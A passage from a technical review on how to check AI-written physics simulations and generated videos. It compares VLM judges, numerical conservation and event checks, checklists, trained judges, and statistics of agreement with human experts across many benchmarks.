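| Judge, 12 frames | 4 (13.3%) | 6 (60%) |
| Judge, 24 frames | 2 (6.7%) | 8 (80%) |
| Data checks | 28 (93.3%) | 10 (100%) |

At every number of frames, the judge missed 30 of the 40 faulty programs, a false acceptance rate of 75%. Neither method flagged any of the originals, so the judge made no false rejections. It found almost none of the geometry faults, and showing it more frames did not help. Its detections of these faults fell from four to two, but that drop is too small to suggest that more frames hurt. More frames may have helped slightly with camera collisions, but that difference is also only two programs.

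The test's design partly explains the size of the gap. A model of 27 billion parameters is not among the strongest judges, and the result may not carry over to GPT-5.6 Sol or its successors. The data checks also had an advantage because they look for overlapping objects, sudden jumps, unsupported hovering and camera collisions, which are exactly the errors that Chen, Tan and colleagues planted. A ball that falls with the wrong acceleration, or a wave with the wrong speed, might pass all of them. The test shows that a check written for a known type of error finds it far more reliably than this judge does, but it does not show how often either method would catch an error that nobody had anticipated.

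The judge can miss an error even when the frames show it. Chen, Tan and colleagues describe another program, written by GPT-6.1, in which cups topple and several pass through their neighbours. The overlap is visible in the frames the judge received, but the judge reported no error in any of its three answers. The data check flagged the overlap. A better judge might catch this kind of error, but better frame sampling would not help.

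### A still scene breaks no laws

WorldSolver itself shows that data checks can miss a failed simulation. One of its tasks is to simulate a wind turbine that starts to turn in a stream of air and leaves a spiral wake of smoke. In GPT-5.6 Sol's version, the rotor barely responds to the air, yet the run received a perfect physical score. The checks compare the change in angular momentum with the torque, and the force of the air on the rotor with the force of the rotor on the air. When almost nothing happens, both sides of each comparison are close to zero, so the run passes.

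In another task, a soft ball covered in tendrils should hit a wall, flatten and spring back. In GPT-5.6 Sol's simulation, the ball barely moves. The simulation still earned a fairly high physical score because a motionless ball keeps its mass, does not turn inside out and has no unexplained change in momentum. The judge had to look for the impact and the recovery, so it was much better placed to detect the failure.

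Even when a simulation moves, obeying conservation laws doesn't make it correct, because a request usually asks for one particular motion out of the many that are physically possible. In one task, friction should hold up an arch of loose blocks. Kimi K2.7-Code's arch stayed up and GLM-5.3's quickly fell apart, but their physical scores were almost the same because a collapsing arch can also obey Newton's laws. In another task, a knitted scarf should slide down a slope and bunch up. Claude Opus 5's scarf flew off the edge instead, again with little effect on its physical score.

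*PhysCodeBench* faces this problem with soft bodies and fluids, which lose energy as they move. For these, it checks that energy never increases, that speeds are bounded at the end, and that objects do not penetrate each other. A motionless scene meets all three conditions. The paper describes them as necessary but not sufficient.

A system that selects programs by their data checks may even drift towards empty scenes. Chen, Tan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing examples to train their scene-writing model. One ranked programs by a single weighted score from the data checks. The other kept programs that passed a threshold on each type of check, then chose those that best matched the request. Human raters reported visible interaction errors in 16.8% of judgements with the single score and 17.3% with the thresholds. But with the single score, only 65.5% of the requested subjects,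 counts, colours and spatial relations appeared in the videos, compared with 73.2% with the thresholds. The single score had favoured programs that removed moving objects or simplified the objects' behaviour.

The loophole is specific to conservation checks. Data checks can also test whether particular events occur. Experts wrote 436 assertions for the 200 test prompts in *PhysCodeBench*, working from the text of each prompt without seeing any program. One requires a ball's first rebound from a trampoline to reach between 0.6 and 0.95 times its starting height. Another requires at least three circular ripples within 0.3 seconds of a raindrop's impact. A simulation in which nothing moves would fail both. *PhysLoop* (2026), a system that uses simulations to improve video generators, similarly checks whether named objects touch, how many times and in what order.

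Event checks take more work to write because each assertion applies to one request and needs an acceptable range, whereas the formula for momentum works for any collision. If a language model writes the assertions, they can misstate the request, as can the criteria it writes for a judge. Some events are also hard to define in numbers. For example, a judge can easily be given the criterion "A wake forms behind the cube", but a program would need a definition of a wake in terms of the velocity field.

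### Getting at the numbers

Data checks also require simulation values, which may not be available. Shende and Camburn could not reliably capture values from running programs, and someone with only a published video does not have access to the values. Even when a system sets an export format in advance, as WorldSolver does, the programs may not follow it.

*WorldCoder-Bench* tests model-written simulations by checking their data. Each program must expose its positions, velocities and other variables in a fixed format while it runs in a browser. An automatic tester clicks, drags or advances the physics, and compares the values before and after each action. The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, scored 27.8% on the main set of 205 tasks. Among the most common failures was "state-schema drift", meaning that the reported variables did not follow the format specified in the prompt. A program with correct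 physics can therefore fail because of a misnamed variable, which would be a false rejection for a user who wanted only the animation.

Data checks can themselves contain mistakes. *WorldCoder-Bench* looks for them by deliberately breaking a working reference program, for instance by deleting an update, changing a physical constant or attaching an event to the wrong object. A check that still passes the broken program needs revision. This method, which software engineers call mutation testing, measures false acceptances only for the faults that developers think to insert. The same broken programs could also be used to test a VLM judge.

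### Reading code, records and images together

Since the two methods miss different things, several systems use both. In *ChronoAgentic*, a VLM only describes what the video shows. A separate program scans the stored trajectories for invalid numbers, sudden jumps, objects that steadily sink, contacts that keep jittering, and values that never change. A review agent then compares the two accounts with the plan for the scene. If the VLM reports that the scene is frozen, the agent looks for movement in the data before it changes any code. Shende and Camburn's system had no such check when its judge called a slowly changing fluid static.

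Wang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the finished videos without access to the data. It rejected one scene because a twig appeared to bend before it broke. The program had built the twig from rigid segments joined in a straight line by breakable welds, so the twig could not bend. The judge passed all ten scenes about conservation of energy, but Wang and colleagues warn that it cannot read a conserved quantity from video, so those passes mean only that the motion looked right.

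*Text2Sim* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the judge the source code. The system writes simulations of rigid objects, soft bodies and cloth from a text request. After each run, an agent called the Critic receives the request, code, numerical records, sampled frames and video. It can return one of three verdicts: pass, repair or insufficient evidence. A repair verdict must cite numerical or visual evidence and name the part of the program to change.

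For the final evaluation on 42 new requests, Xiong and colleagues use two separate scores. An evaluator that sees only the request and the video gives the visual score. The physical score comes from an evaluator that also has the code and the runtime records. It breaks the request into small requirements and marks each as met, partly met or unmet. The results go into four categories: the scene $S$, the bodies in it $B$, their actions $A$ and the rendering $R$. The formula is

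$$S_{\text{physical}} = 0.20\,S + 0.275\,B + 0.275\,A + 0.25\,R - P,$$

where $P$ is a penalty for anything that the request explicitly forbids. Some faults also put a ceiling on the total. A result that consists mainly of scripted animation instead of simulation cannot score above 40, however well it does on everything else.

One request shows why the code matters. It was for a soft dolphin that a strong force drags through a tube much narrower than its body. Code2Worlds, a rival system, produced a video with a visual score of 69.70, the second highest of the five systems, but a physical score of 39.85. The code moved and squeezed the dolphin mainly by blending between stored shapes, called shape keys, instead of computing the effect of forces. A viewer can't reliably tell this from the video. Some data checks might miss it too, since a scripted dolphin can keep its mass and avoid the tube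 walls.

The audit is less exact than a residual, because a language model still decides whether the evidence meets each requirement. A quarter of the physical score is for rendering, and 30% of that is for aesthetics, so 7.5% of the score depends on appearance rather than physics. Xiong and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation without the code or without the records, so the contribution of each is unknown.

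Sixty participants watched pairs of videos without knowing which system had made them, and chose the one with more plausible physics. Their ranking of the five systems matched the ranking by physical score, with Text2Sim first and Code2Worlds last. The visual score put Code2Worlds fourth, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max. But the participants, like the experts who checked WorldSolver's judge, saw only the videos, so their agreement with the physical score provides little evidence about faults that only the code or the records could reveal.

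## The case for improving the judge

A VLM that gives a wrong verdict may still be able to judge physics. The question may have been vague, or the judge may use the rating scale differently from people. On this view, developers should change how they prompt, train and equip the judge before they give up on it.

Most of the evidence comes from AI-generated video, not simulation code. A video generator produces moving pictures without computing positions or forces, so objects in its videos may vanish, melt or merge. A simulation program tracks its objects, so they seldom disappear, and its faults are more often a wrong coefficient or boundary condition, which can produce smooth, believable motion. Generated videos also have no reference solution, so researchers compare the judge's scores with human ratings of how plausible the physics looks.

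### Naming the errors

The wording of the question can make a large difference. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had four video generators continue scenes from 80 starting frames of robot recordings, for example by pouring tea or wiping a table. With variants of some scenes, this gave 439 videos. A member of the research team rated each video's physical plausibility from 1 to 4. Ten open-weight VLMs rated the same videos from eight frames per video, using two different questions.

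The general question asked how physically plausible the video was. The specific question asked the judge to count only these errors: objects that pass through each other, appear or vanish, float without support, change shape impossibly, or move with nothing touching them. It also asked the judge to ignore whether the robot succeeded and the amount of movement. The table shows the AUC for the 320 videos whose description matched the starting frame.

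| Judge | General question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average of all ten | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The specific question both listed errors and told the judge to ignore movement. Either may have helped, but Milkey and colleagues did not test them separately. One generator, MAGI, often left its robot nearly still, and the human raters tended to find its videos plausible because nothing visibly went wrong. A judge that marks down a motionless robot would disagree with the raters until it was told to ignore movement.

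A second test suggests that the new wording also helps with other kinds of video. On 926 videos from VideoPhy-2, a broader collection of AI-generated clips with human ratings, Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 0.645 to 0.720, and two smaller Qwen models gained 0.04 and 0.07. These gains are much smaller than 0.20, and the test left out all videos with a middling human rating, which are presumably the hardest to classify. Asking about errors also doesn't guarantee that a judge will find them. The judge in *VideoRSI* was asked directly about errors but missed nearly all the geometric faults.

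For 30 of the scenes, Milkey and colleagues also wrote a second description that included a property not visible in the starting frame. One said that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. The judge received the property and the expected outcome, and had to decide whether the video matched them. Qwen3-VL-32B reached an AUC of only 0.57 on this task, compared with 0.76 for general plausibility on the same videos. None of the ten models did better than 0.62.

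This failure matters a great deal for simulations. A request often specifies a viscosity, friction coefficient or diffusivity, and a program that uses the wrong value can still produce motion that would be right for another material. Similarly, human raters found 47 of the 119 hidden-property videos plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not follow the stated property.

The human labels may partly explain the low AUC. Raters gave a low score both when a video contradicted the property and when nothing happened that could reveal it. Only one person rated each video, so agreement between raters is unknown.

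### Dividing a law into smaller questions

*PhyGround* extends this idea with a checklist for each physical law. The one for impenetrability includes checking whether any object passes through another solid object. Using a checklist brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, closer to those of human raters.

| Area of physics | Human average | Gemini, no checklist | Gemini, with checklist |
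|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bodies | 2.95 | 1.76 | 2.29 |
| Fluids | 3.57 | 1.86 | 3.29 |
| Reflections and shadows | 3.62 | 2.64 | 3.28 |

For two Qwen3.5 models, the same checklist widened the gap between the model's average and the human average in all three areas. For solid bodies, the smaller model's gap grew from 48% to 56%.

The two results could both arise because the checklist mainly raises scores. Gemini's scores were too low and Qwen's overall scores were too high, so raising them would make Gemini more accurate and Qwen less accurate, without helping either model tell good videos from bad ones. Most of the checklist items are questions about violations, so a judge that answers "no" to each of them has a reason to give a high score. Average scores cannot rule out this explanation.

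Asking the judge to answer each item in writing before scoring had mixed effects. Gemini's average for solid bodies improved to 2.65, but its average for fluids fell back to 2.84. Claude Opus 4.7's overall error rose from 13.1% to 29.8%. Developers therefore have to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

A judge may also detect an error without identifying its type. Milkey and colleagues asked their ten models to choose the main problem from a list. Among faulty videos, the average AUC for recognising a given type of error was between 0.53 and 0.58 for most types. Fluids were the exception at 0.82, perhaps because a fluid error requires a visible liquid, which is easy to spot. Two thirds of the faulty videos had more than one type of error, which made the task harder. Still, a system that uses the judge's explanation to decide which part of a program to repair would often choose the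 wrong part.

### Training on human scores

Developers can train a judge on examples instead of explaining the rating scale in a prompt. *PhyGround* collected ratings from 459 people, removed the careless ones, and used the rest to train an open judge, PhyJudge-9B. The training videos came from seven generators and the test videos from an eighth, Google's Veo 3.1. Training took less than two hours on four GPUs.

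PhyJudge-9B had an error of 3.3%, compared with 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.6% for an untrained Qwen3.5 model of the same size. The error for each criterion is

$$E = \frac{|\bar{J} - \bar{H}|}{\bar{H}},$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the judge's average score over the test videos and $\bar{H}$ is the human average. The overall figure averages these errors over the criteria.

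Because the formula compares averages, it can hide large errors on individual videos. If people give two videos 1 and 5, and the judge gives them 5 and 1, the error is zero. As a baseline, a judge that gave every video the average human score for the seven training generators would have an error of about 15% on Veo's videos, based on the published averages. That is slightly better than Gemini's error. PhyJudge-9B, with an error of 3.3%, clearly beats this baseline, so it must have responded to something in Veo's videos, which people rated higher than most of the training videos. But this error does not measure how well it separates good Veo videos from bad ones. The test also reuses the 250 scenes from training, so it does not cover new scenes.

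A trained judge also learns what its raters count as an error. In one video, a player was supposed to kick a ball against a fence, but neither the kick nor the bounce happened. The raters gave it 1 out of 5 for momentum, while Gemini gave it 5. In *PhysicsLENS*, by contrast, a nearly static video received the top score for plausibility. Counting missing motion as an error is defensible, and so is ignoring it, but a developer needs to choose one convention before collecting labels for simulations.

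Regardless of these results, PhyJudge-9B has the practical advantage that its weights are public and fixed, so anyone can repeat an evaluation later with the same judge. That may not be possible with a commercial model, because the company can change it at any time.

### Fitting the categories to the judge

Cao and colleagues leave the model as it is and change what it scores. Their method, JudgeFit, starts with 200 videos that people have rated from 1 to 5. The judge writes free-form descriptions of the physical errors it identifies, and a language model groups these descriptions into categories. The judge then scores each video for the severity of each type of error.

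Next, ridge regression finds a weight for each category. If $s_i$ is the judge's severity score for category $i$, the predicted human rating is

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i \beta_i s_i,$$

and the method chooses the weights $\beta_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{videos}} (y - \hat{y})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \beta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual squared error. The second keeps the weights small, so that a few unusual videos cannot produce extreme values.

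An editing model uses the results to revise the categories. It drops any category whose scores have almost no correlation with human ratings, and rewrites the definition of any category whose weight is positive on some subsets of the videos and negative on others. It merges two categories that rank the videos almost identically, and adds a new one when the predictions repeatedly miss the same kind of error. The judge then scores all the videos again.

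A change survives only if it increases

$$J = \rho_{\text{full}} + (\rho_{\text{full}} - \rho_{\text{halo}}),$$

where $\rho_{\text{full}}$ is the Spearman correlation between predicted and human ratings, and $\rho_{\text{halo}}$ is the correlation when the prediction uses only the average severity. The second part rewards categories that add something to a general impression of quality. For example, categories with correlations of 0.40 and 0.38 would score 0.42, while categories with 0.39 and 0.30 would score 0.48. The method would prefer the second set, despite its slightly lower agreement with people.

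Cao and colleagues tested 16 VLMs on 100 other videos. The average Spearman correlation was 0.239 with four fixed areas of physics as categories. Using the judge's own initial categories raised it to 0.274, and the editing raised it to 0.315. Every model did better than it had with the fixed categories, but the gains varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on went from 0.346 to 0.484, while MiMo-v2.5 went from 0.317 to 0.330. With 100 videos, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.1, so many of the individual gains are uncertain.

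Even after fitting, the judge's ranking correlated only weakly with the human ranking (0.315), accounting for about a tenth of its variation. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a correlation of 0.713 in WorldSolver without fitting, though the videos, criteria and raters were different.

Dropping the categories that a judge scores badly also risks removing criteria that matter. Momentum and rigidity appeared in the final categories of 15 of the 16 models, but buoyancy and surface tension appeared in only two each. If a simulation has to get buoyancy right, the developer cannot remove that criterion just because the judge has trouble with it. Knowing which categories a judge scores badly is still useful, because it shows which criteria need a different judge or a data check.

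Some models seemed unable to judge at all. InternVL3-8B reported no errors in any video, so Cao and colleagues excluded it. Yet it reached an AUC of 0.65 in *PhysicsLENS* with the specific question, possibly because Milkey and colleagues calculated an average rating from the probabilities it assigned to the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of using its written answer. A model that would always write "4" may still assign slightly more probability to "3" when something looks wrong.

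### Measuring the motion

A judge can also receive measurements taken from the video. *Benchmarking Scientific Understanding and Reasoning for Video Generation using VideoScience-Bench* (Hu, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a judge for videos of science experiments. In one video, someone holds a balloon containing a little water near a candle flame. The water absorbs heat, so the balloon should not burst right away.

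In VideoScience-Judge, a language model first writes a checklist for each experiment. Computer-vision programs locate the objects in the video, track them across frames and measure their motion. GPT-5 Pro then scores the video and must cite particular frames to support its deductions.

Experts rated videos from seven generators. The judge's ranking of the generators had a Spearman correlation with theirs of 0.89 without the checklist or the vision programs, and 0.96 with the checklist. Adding the vision programs as well left it unchanged. With only seven generators to rank, these numbers are less impressive than they look. A correlation of 0.96 means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Hu and colleagues also report a pairwise statistic, which implies that the checklist reduced wrongly ordered pairs from two to one, out of 21.

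The vision programs made some scores more realistic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge with a checklist overrated how well objects kept their identity by an average of 0.24, and the programs reduced this to 0.18. But when the judge scored whether motion and interactions followed physical laws, the overrating rose from 0.27 to 0.29. Tracking an object helps the judge see that it has changed into something else, but not work out what force should have acted on it.

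Milkey and colleagues used simpler measurements, such as the change between frames and the paths of up to 120 tracked points. From 38 measurements per video, they selected the five that best matched human ratings in the training data. Adding these five to a single VLM asked the general question raised the average AUC from 0.53 to 0.61 for plausibility and from 0.58 to 0.72 for detecting whether a video contained any violation.

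The measurements account for most of that result. Without a VLM, they reached 0.70 for detecting violations. The method often selected the share of tracked points that disappeared away from the edge of the frame, which suggests that an object has vanished. Objects often vanish in generated video but probably rarely do in simulations. Adding the measurements also did not improve the plausibility scores of the best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B with the specific question, whose AUC on the matching videos went from 0.75 to 0.74.

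Milkey and colleagues compared these results with a baseline that gives each video the average human rating of the generator that made it, without using the video itself. In predicting the plausibility of the hidden-property videos, this baseline reached an AUC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.71 of the full system, which combined ten VLMs with the measurements. In predicting whether a video followed the hidden property, the baseline reached 0.68 and the full system 0.71.

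The baseline does so well because the generators were very different. MAGI's hidden-property videos averaged 3.10 out of 4 for plausibility but 1.10 for following the property, and its robot completed only 7% of the tasks. A program that measures movement could get a good AUC for both questions just by learning to recognise MAGI's videos. Milkey and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden-property result does not show that their system can tell whether a video followed a particular property.

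Comparing only videos from the same generator removes this shortcut, because the baseline then scores exactly 0.5. An automated evaluator still reached 0.67 on this comparison for the plausibility of the hidden-property videos, so it was using information in the videos themselves. Tests on simulation code should likewise compare outputs from the same generator.

### Scoring smoothness without a language model

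Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, replace the VLM with an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Similar pictures usually get similar lists. A video therefore becomes a path through a space with many dimensions, with one point $z_t$ for each frame. The step from one frame to the next is $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$, and the angle between two successive steps is

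$$\theta_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right).$$

Ordinary motion tends to give a fairly smooth path. If an object vanishes or passes through a wall, the path may jump or bend sharply. GeoPhys measures this roughness in several ways, including how much step lengths and angles vary and how large the change $v_{t+1} - v_t$ is. It uses four encoders trained on still images, with no training on video or physics. For each encoder, Internò and colleagues selected the measure that worked best on a separate part of one benchmark, LikePhys.

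The GeoPhys tests used 650 pairs of videos from LikePhys and 506 from another benchmark, IntPhys2. Both benchmarks use computer graphics, which makes their videos closer to rendered simulations than most other videos in this research. The two videos in a pair begin the same way, but one breaks a physical rule. GeoPhys picks the video with the rougher path as the one that breaks the rule, and random guessing would be right half the time.

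| Method | LikePhys | IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
| GeoPhys, one encoder | 78–81% | 59–62% |
| GeoPhys, majority of four encoders | 90.9% | 77.5% |
| GeoPhys, most confident encoder decides | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 55.6% |
| Humans | – | 96.4% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind current models, so their results are weak evidence of what a VLM judge could do today. On LikePhys, Internò and colleagues compared GeoPhys with video generators rather than VLMs, and the best generator scored 56.4%.

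The jump from about 60% to 93.3% on IntPhys2 needs some explanation. For each pair, the encoder that finds the largest difference, relative to its usual range, makes the decision. Suppose each encoder decides a quarter of the pairs and is right on 93.3% of them. To have an overall accuracy of 60.5%, it must be right on about half of the others:

$$\frac{0.605 - 0.25 \times 0.933}{0.75} \approx 0.50.$$

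Each encoder would have to be almost always right when it has the strongest signal and no better than chance the rest of the time. This is possible, because different encoders did best on different kinds of violation, but the pattern is striking enough that someone should check it on new data.

Choosing between paired videos is also much easier than judging one simulation. The objects, lighting and camera are the same in both, so most of the difference in roughness comes from the violation. The paired test also guarantees that exactly one video is wrong. Someone who has just written a simulation has only one animation and no correct version to compare it with. When Internò and colleagues scored videos separately and applied one threshold to all of them, the best combination had an AUC of 0.90 on LikePhys and 0.82 on IntPhys2. Single encoders reached only 0.57 to 0.61 on IntPhys2.

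A threshold would probably be harder to set for a varied collection of simulations, because a correct collision involves a sudden change of direction and a correct turbulent flow is irregular throughout. Some faults also make motion smoother, so an animation that wrongly shows diffusion instead of a wave could easily get the better score. The method may also favour too little movement. When Internò and colleagues used different methods to pick the best of 16 generated continuations of real footage, GeoPhys's picks came closest to what actually happened. But the methods whose picks were closer also tended to select videos with less movement, which Internò and colleagues interpret as the removal of spurious motion.

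GeoPhys cannot detect when a video plays backwards. Reversing the frames reverses the order of the steps and flips the sign of each one, but it doesn't change their lengths, the angles between them, or the size of the changes between successive steps. A film of heat gathering into a hot spot therefore gets the same score as a film of heat spreading out.

### Labels from broken programs

Simulation developers can break a working program on purpose, as *WorldCoder-Bench* does to test its data checks, and render both versions. This gives them reliably labeled pairs without human rating, a resource that researchers on generated video lack. Such pairs could train a judge like PhyJudge-9B or replace the human ratings in JudgeFit's regression. The judge would then learn what is correct instead of what looks plausible to people.

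These labels would also have limits. A judge trained on some kinds of fault may miss others. Some changes aren't visible in the picture, and training on them would teach the judge to guess. A developer could find many of these cases before training by comparing the two sets of frames.

Developers also control what the picture shows. *PhyGround* leaves out heat conduction because temperature is invisible in ordinary video, but a simulation can draw temperature as colour. The judge would then have to read a colour scale correctly, as it must with a plot. *PhyGround* also excludes waves, because they require precise spatial patterns, and energy, because no one can observe it directly. A program could print the total energy on every frame, but a program that can calculate the total can also check it without a VLM.

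## What agreement with human experts shows

Supporters of VLM judges usually defend them by citing how closely they agree with people. Agreement tends to be low for AI-generated video and much higher for scientific plots, rendered volumes and interactive demonstrations, where several teams have compared judges with human raters directly. Critics mostly accept these figures but doubt that they measure whether a judge can tell correct physics from incorrect physics.

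### Marking against a correct picture

*ASTROVISBENCH* (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write code for 432 plotting tasks from astronomy notebooks. The original plot from each notebook served as the reference. Each new plot received one of three grades: no error, a minor error that a small change to the code would fix, or a major error that made the plot convey something very different.

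Five professional astronomers graded 270 plots, two for each of 135 tasks. All five graded the plots for 30 of these tasks, so Joseph and colleagues could measure how well the astronomers agreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.53. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of astronomers was 0.69.

Five VLMs then graded the plots for the same 30 tasks. Each judge received the request, both plots and the code for both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades correlated most strongly with the astronomers' average grade, at 0.822. The correlations for the other four judges ranged from 0.723 to 0.816.

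It may look as if the judge, at 0.822, did better than the astronomers, at 0.69. But 0.69 is the correlation between two individuals, while 0.822 is the correlation with an average of five people, which smooths out individual quirks. If experts correlate with one another at $r$, another expert of the same quality should correlate with the average of $k$ experts at about

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}}.$$

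For $r = 0.69$ and $k = 5$ this gives 0.80, so the judge did about as well as a sixth astronomer would. That is still a good result, though with only 60 plots a rough 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 0.72 to 0.89. Joseph and colleagues also chose the best of five judges using the same plots on which they measured its agreement, which biases the figure slightly upward.

*Code4Scene* (2026), a benchmark for code that builds 3D scenes, shows the effect of averaging. Its judge agreed with 86.9% of pairwise preferences in a consensus ranking, but only 79.4% of individual annotators' preferences. The annotators agreed with one another 81.0% of the time.

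*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on scientific visualizations, such as volume renderings of medical scans and streamlines of air flow. Twelve experts and three VLM judges scored 21 outputs on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 10. They all saw the task, a correct image, the output and the rubric. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.669 among the experts. Ai and colleagues then dropped two experts whose scores consistently differed from the rest, which raised alpha to 0.719. They compared the VLM judges with the average score of the other ten experts.

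| Judge | Pearson correlation with experts | Average error (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.808 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.764 | 1.69 |

By the same formula, one more expert like the remaining ten would correlate with their average at about 0.83, so the two best judges came close to the level of a single expert. Dropping the two dissenters is harder to defend. They may have been careless, but they may also have noticed faults that the others missed. Removing them makes the human standard more consistent but not more accurate.

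An average error of about 1.5 points could still put some scores on the wrong side of a pass mark.

### What a checklist adds

Both of these studies gave the judge a correct image for reference, but no such image exists for a new simulation. *InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the reference image matters. The benchmark asks language models to write web pages that demonstrate scientific ideas with sliders and buttons, based on examples from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project. An automatic tester operates the controls and takes a screenshot, which Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores, normally with a reference image and a checklist. Human experts scored 30 outputs, and the researchers varied what the judge received.

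| Judge's input | Spearman correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, reference and checklist | 0.883 |
| Screenshot and checklist | 0.822 |
| Screenshot alone | 0.736 |
| Screenshot and reference | 0.384 |
| Code alone | 0.141 |

The result without a reference, 0.822, is the most relevant to simulations and suggests that a good checklist can largely replace a correct picture. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these checklists from material about existing demonstrations, so they could include values that the correct picture should show. A checklist for a simulation that nobody has run before would have to be less specific.

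The judge did much worse with a reference but no checklist than with the screenshot alone. Chen, Liu and colleagues think the judge then relied on overall resemblance and favoured outputs that looked plausible but were scientifically wrong. A reference seems to help only when the judge is also told which differences matter.

Thirty outputs is a small sample, and even that number is in some doubt. The p-values published with these correlations would require from about 80 to more than 1,000 scores, so it is unclear how many scores each correlation used. The correlations by discipline, which have the same problem, were 0.962 for chemistry, 0.812 for physics, 0.803 for mathematics, 0.702 for earth science and 0.691 for computer science. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the two lowest to crowded pictures with several panels and to layouts that can be partly correct. That is plausible, but if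 the 30 outputs covered the five disciplines evenly, each correlation rests on about six outputs and the order could easily change in a new sample.

They also inspected 200 of the judge's decisions by hand and considered fewer than 5% of them wrong. The errors were of five kinds:

- misreading axis values or parameter labels
- treating a difference in colour or line thickness as a scientific error
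- overlooking the correct parts of a crowded screenshot
- penalizing a valid alternative layout
- misjudging moving content from a still image

The last kind is the most worrying for simulations, because the models judging them nearly always see only still frames. The 5% figure covers all decisions, so the error rate on moving content could be considerably higher.

The highest agreement comes from *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), in which language models drew charts from scientific papers, company filings and market reports. A small VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-Flash, answered yes-or-no questions about each chart. Two people independently answered the same questions, and a third settled any disagreements. The judge matched the human answer on 94.1% of 2,339 questions about 180 charts, with a kappa of 0.852.

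The questions were easier than most questions about physics. They covered the requested layout, the chart's readability, and visible patterns in the data, such as whether one bar is taller than another or whether a line rises. Tang and colleagues told the model writing the data-pattern questions to avoid any that required reading exact values from an axis. Part of the 94.1% therefore reflects the choice of questions.

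Agreement drops sharply when the criteria are vaguer. *VisJudge-Bench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,090 charts and dashboards collected from the web. Crowd workers rated qualities ranging from faithful presentation of the data to colour harmony, and three experts reviewed the ratings. GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.428 with the final human scores, while a model trained on such human scores reached 0.687. In *VisPuzzle* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 60% of judgements about images that combine several charts.

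Ai and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and found that its correlation with experts was 0.764, so the model alone does not explain the poor result in *VisPuzzle*. They found the best agreement on explicit, visible properties, such as whether a structure had the right colour or opacity. Agreement was weaker on overall quality and on questions that required several steps of reasoning from the image.

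### When most outputs are wrong

A high agreement rate can also come from a lopsided test set. Suppose 90 of 100 simulations are wrong. A judge that always answers "fail" agrees with a perfect expert 90 times. Another judge passes 8 of the 10 correct simulations and rejects 80 of the 90 wrong ones, so it agrees with the expert only 88 times.

| | Always fails | Examines the output |
|---|---|---|
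| Right simulations passed (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong simulations rejected (of 90) | 90 | 80 |
| Agreement with expert | 90% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 |

The second judge is far more useful, even though it agrees with the expert less often, and kappa reflects this.

Lopsided test sets are common in this field. In the astronomy benchmark, the judge found an error in about 86% of the plots that GPT-4o's code produced. If the judge was right about every plot, always answering "error" would be correct about 86% of the time. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* reports 87.8% agreement, but a judge that marked everything as a failure would get roughly 65%.

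The result from Tang and colleagues holds up better. An accuracy of 94.1% and a kappa of 0.852 together imply a chance agreement of

$$p_e = 1 - \frac{1-0.941}{1-0.852} \approx 0.60.$$

If the judge and the annotators answered "yes" about equally often, always giving the more common answer would have been right about 72% of the time. The judge did much better than that, so it must have distinguished good charts from bad ones.

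### Ranking systems is easier than judging simulations

*PhysCodeBench* warns that a score can rank systems well and still misjudge single outputs. This can happen even with a very poor judge. Suppose system A gets the physics right in 70% of its simulations and system B in 50%. A judge passes a right simulation 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, only slightly better than chance. It will pass about 54% of A's simulations and 50% of B's. With 1,000 simulations from each system, it will rank A above B about 96% of the time because the errors largely average out, even though each verdict has a 40% chance of being wrong.

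*WMEval* (2026) tests world models, which generate video of a scene that a user can move through. Three people scored 126 videos without knowing which system had made them, using the same rubric as the VLM judge. The averages, rescaled to 0–1, were as follows.

| System | Judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Unity (a conventional game engine, as reference) | 0.917 | 0.904 |
| LingBot-World | 0.890 | 0.843 |
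| Project Genie | 0.890 | 0.780 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.778 | 0.522 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.505 |

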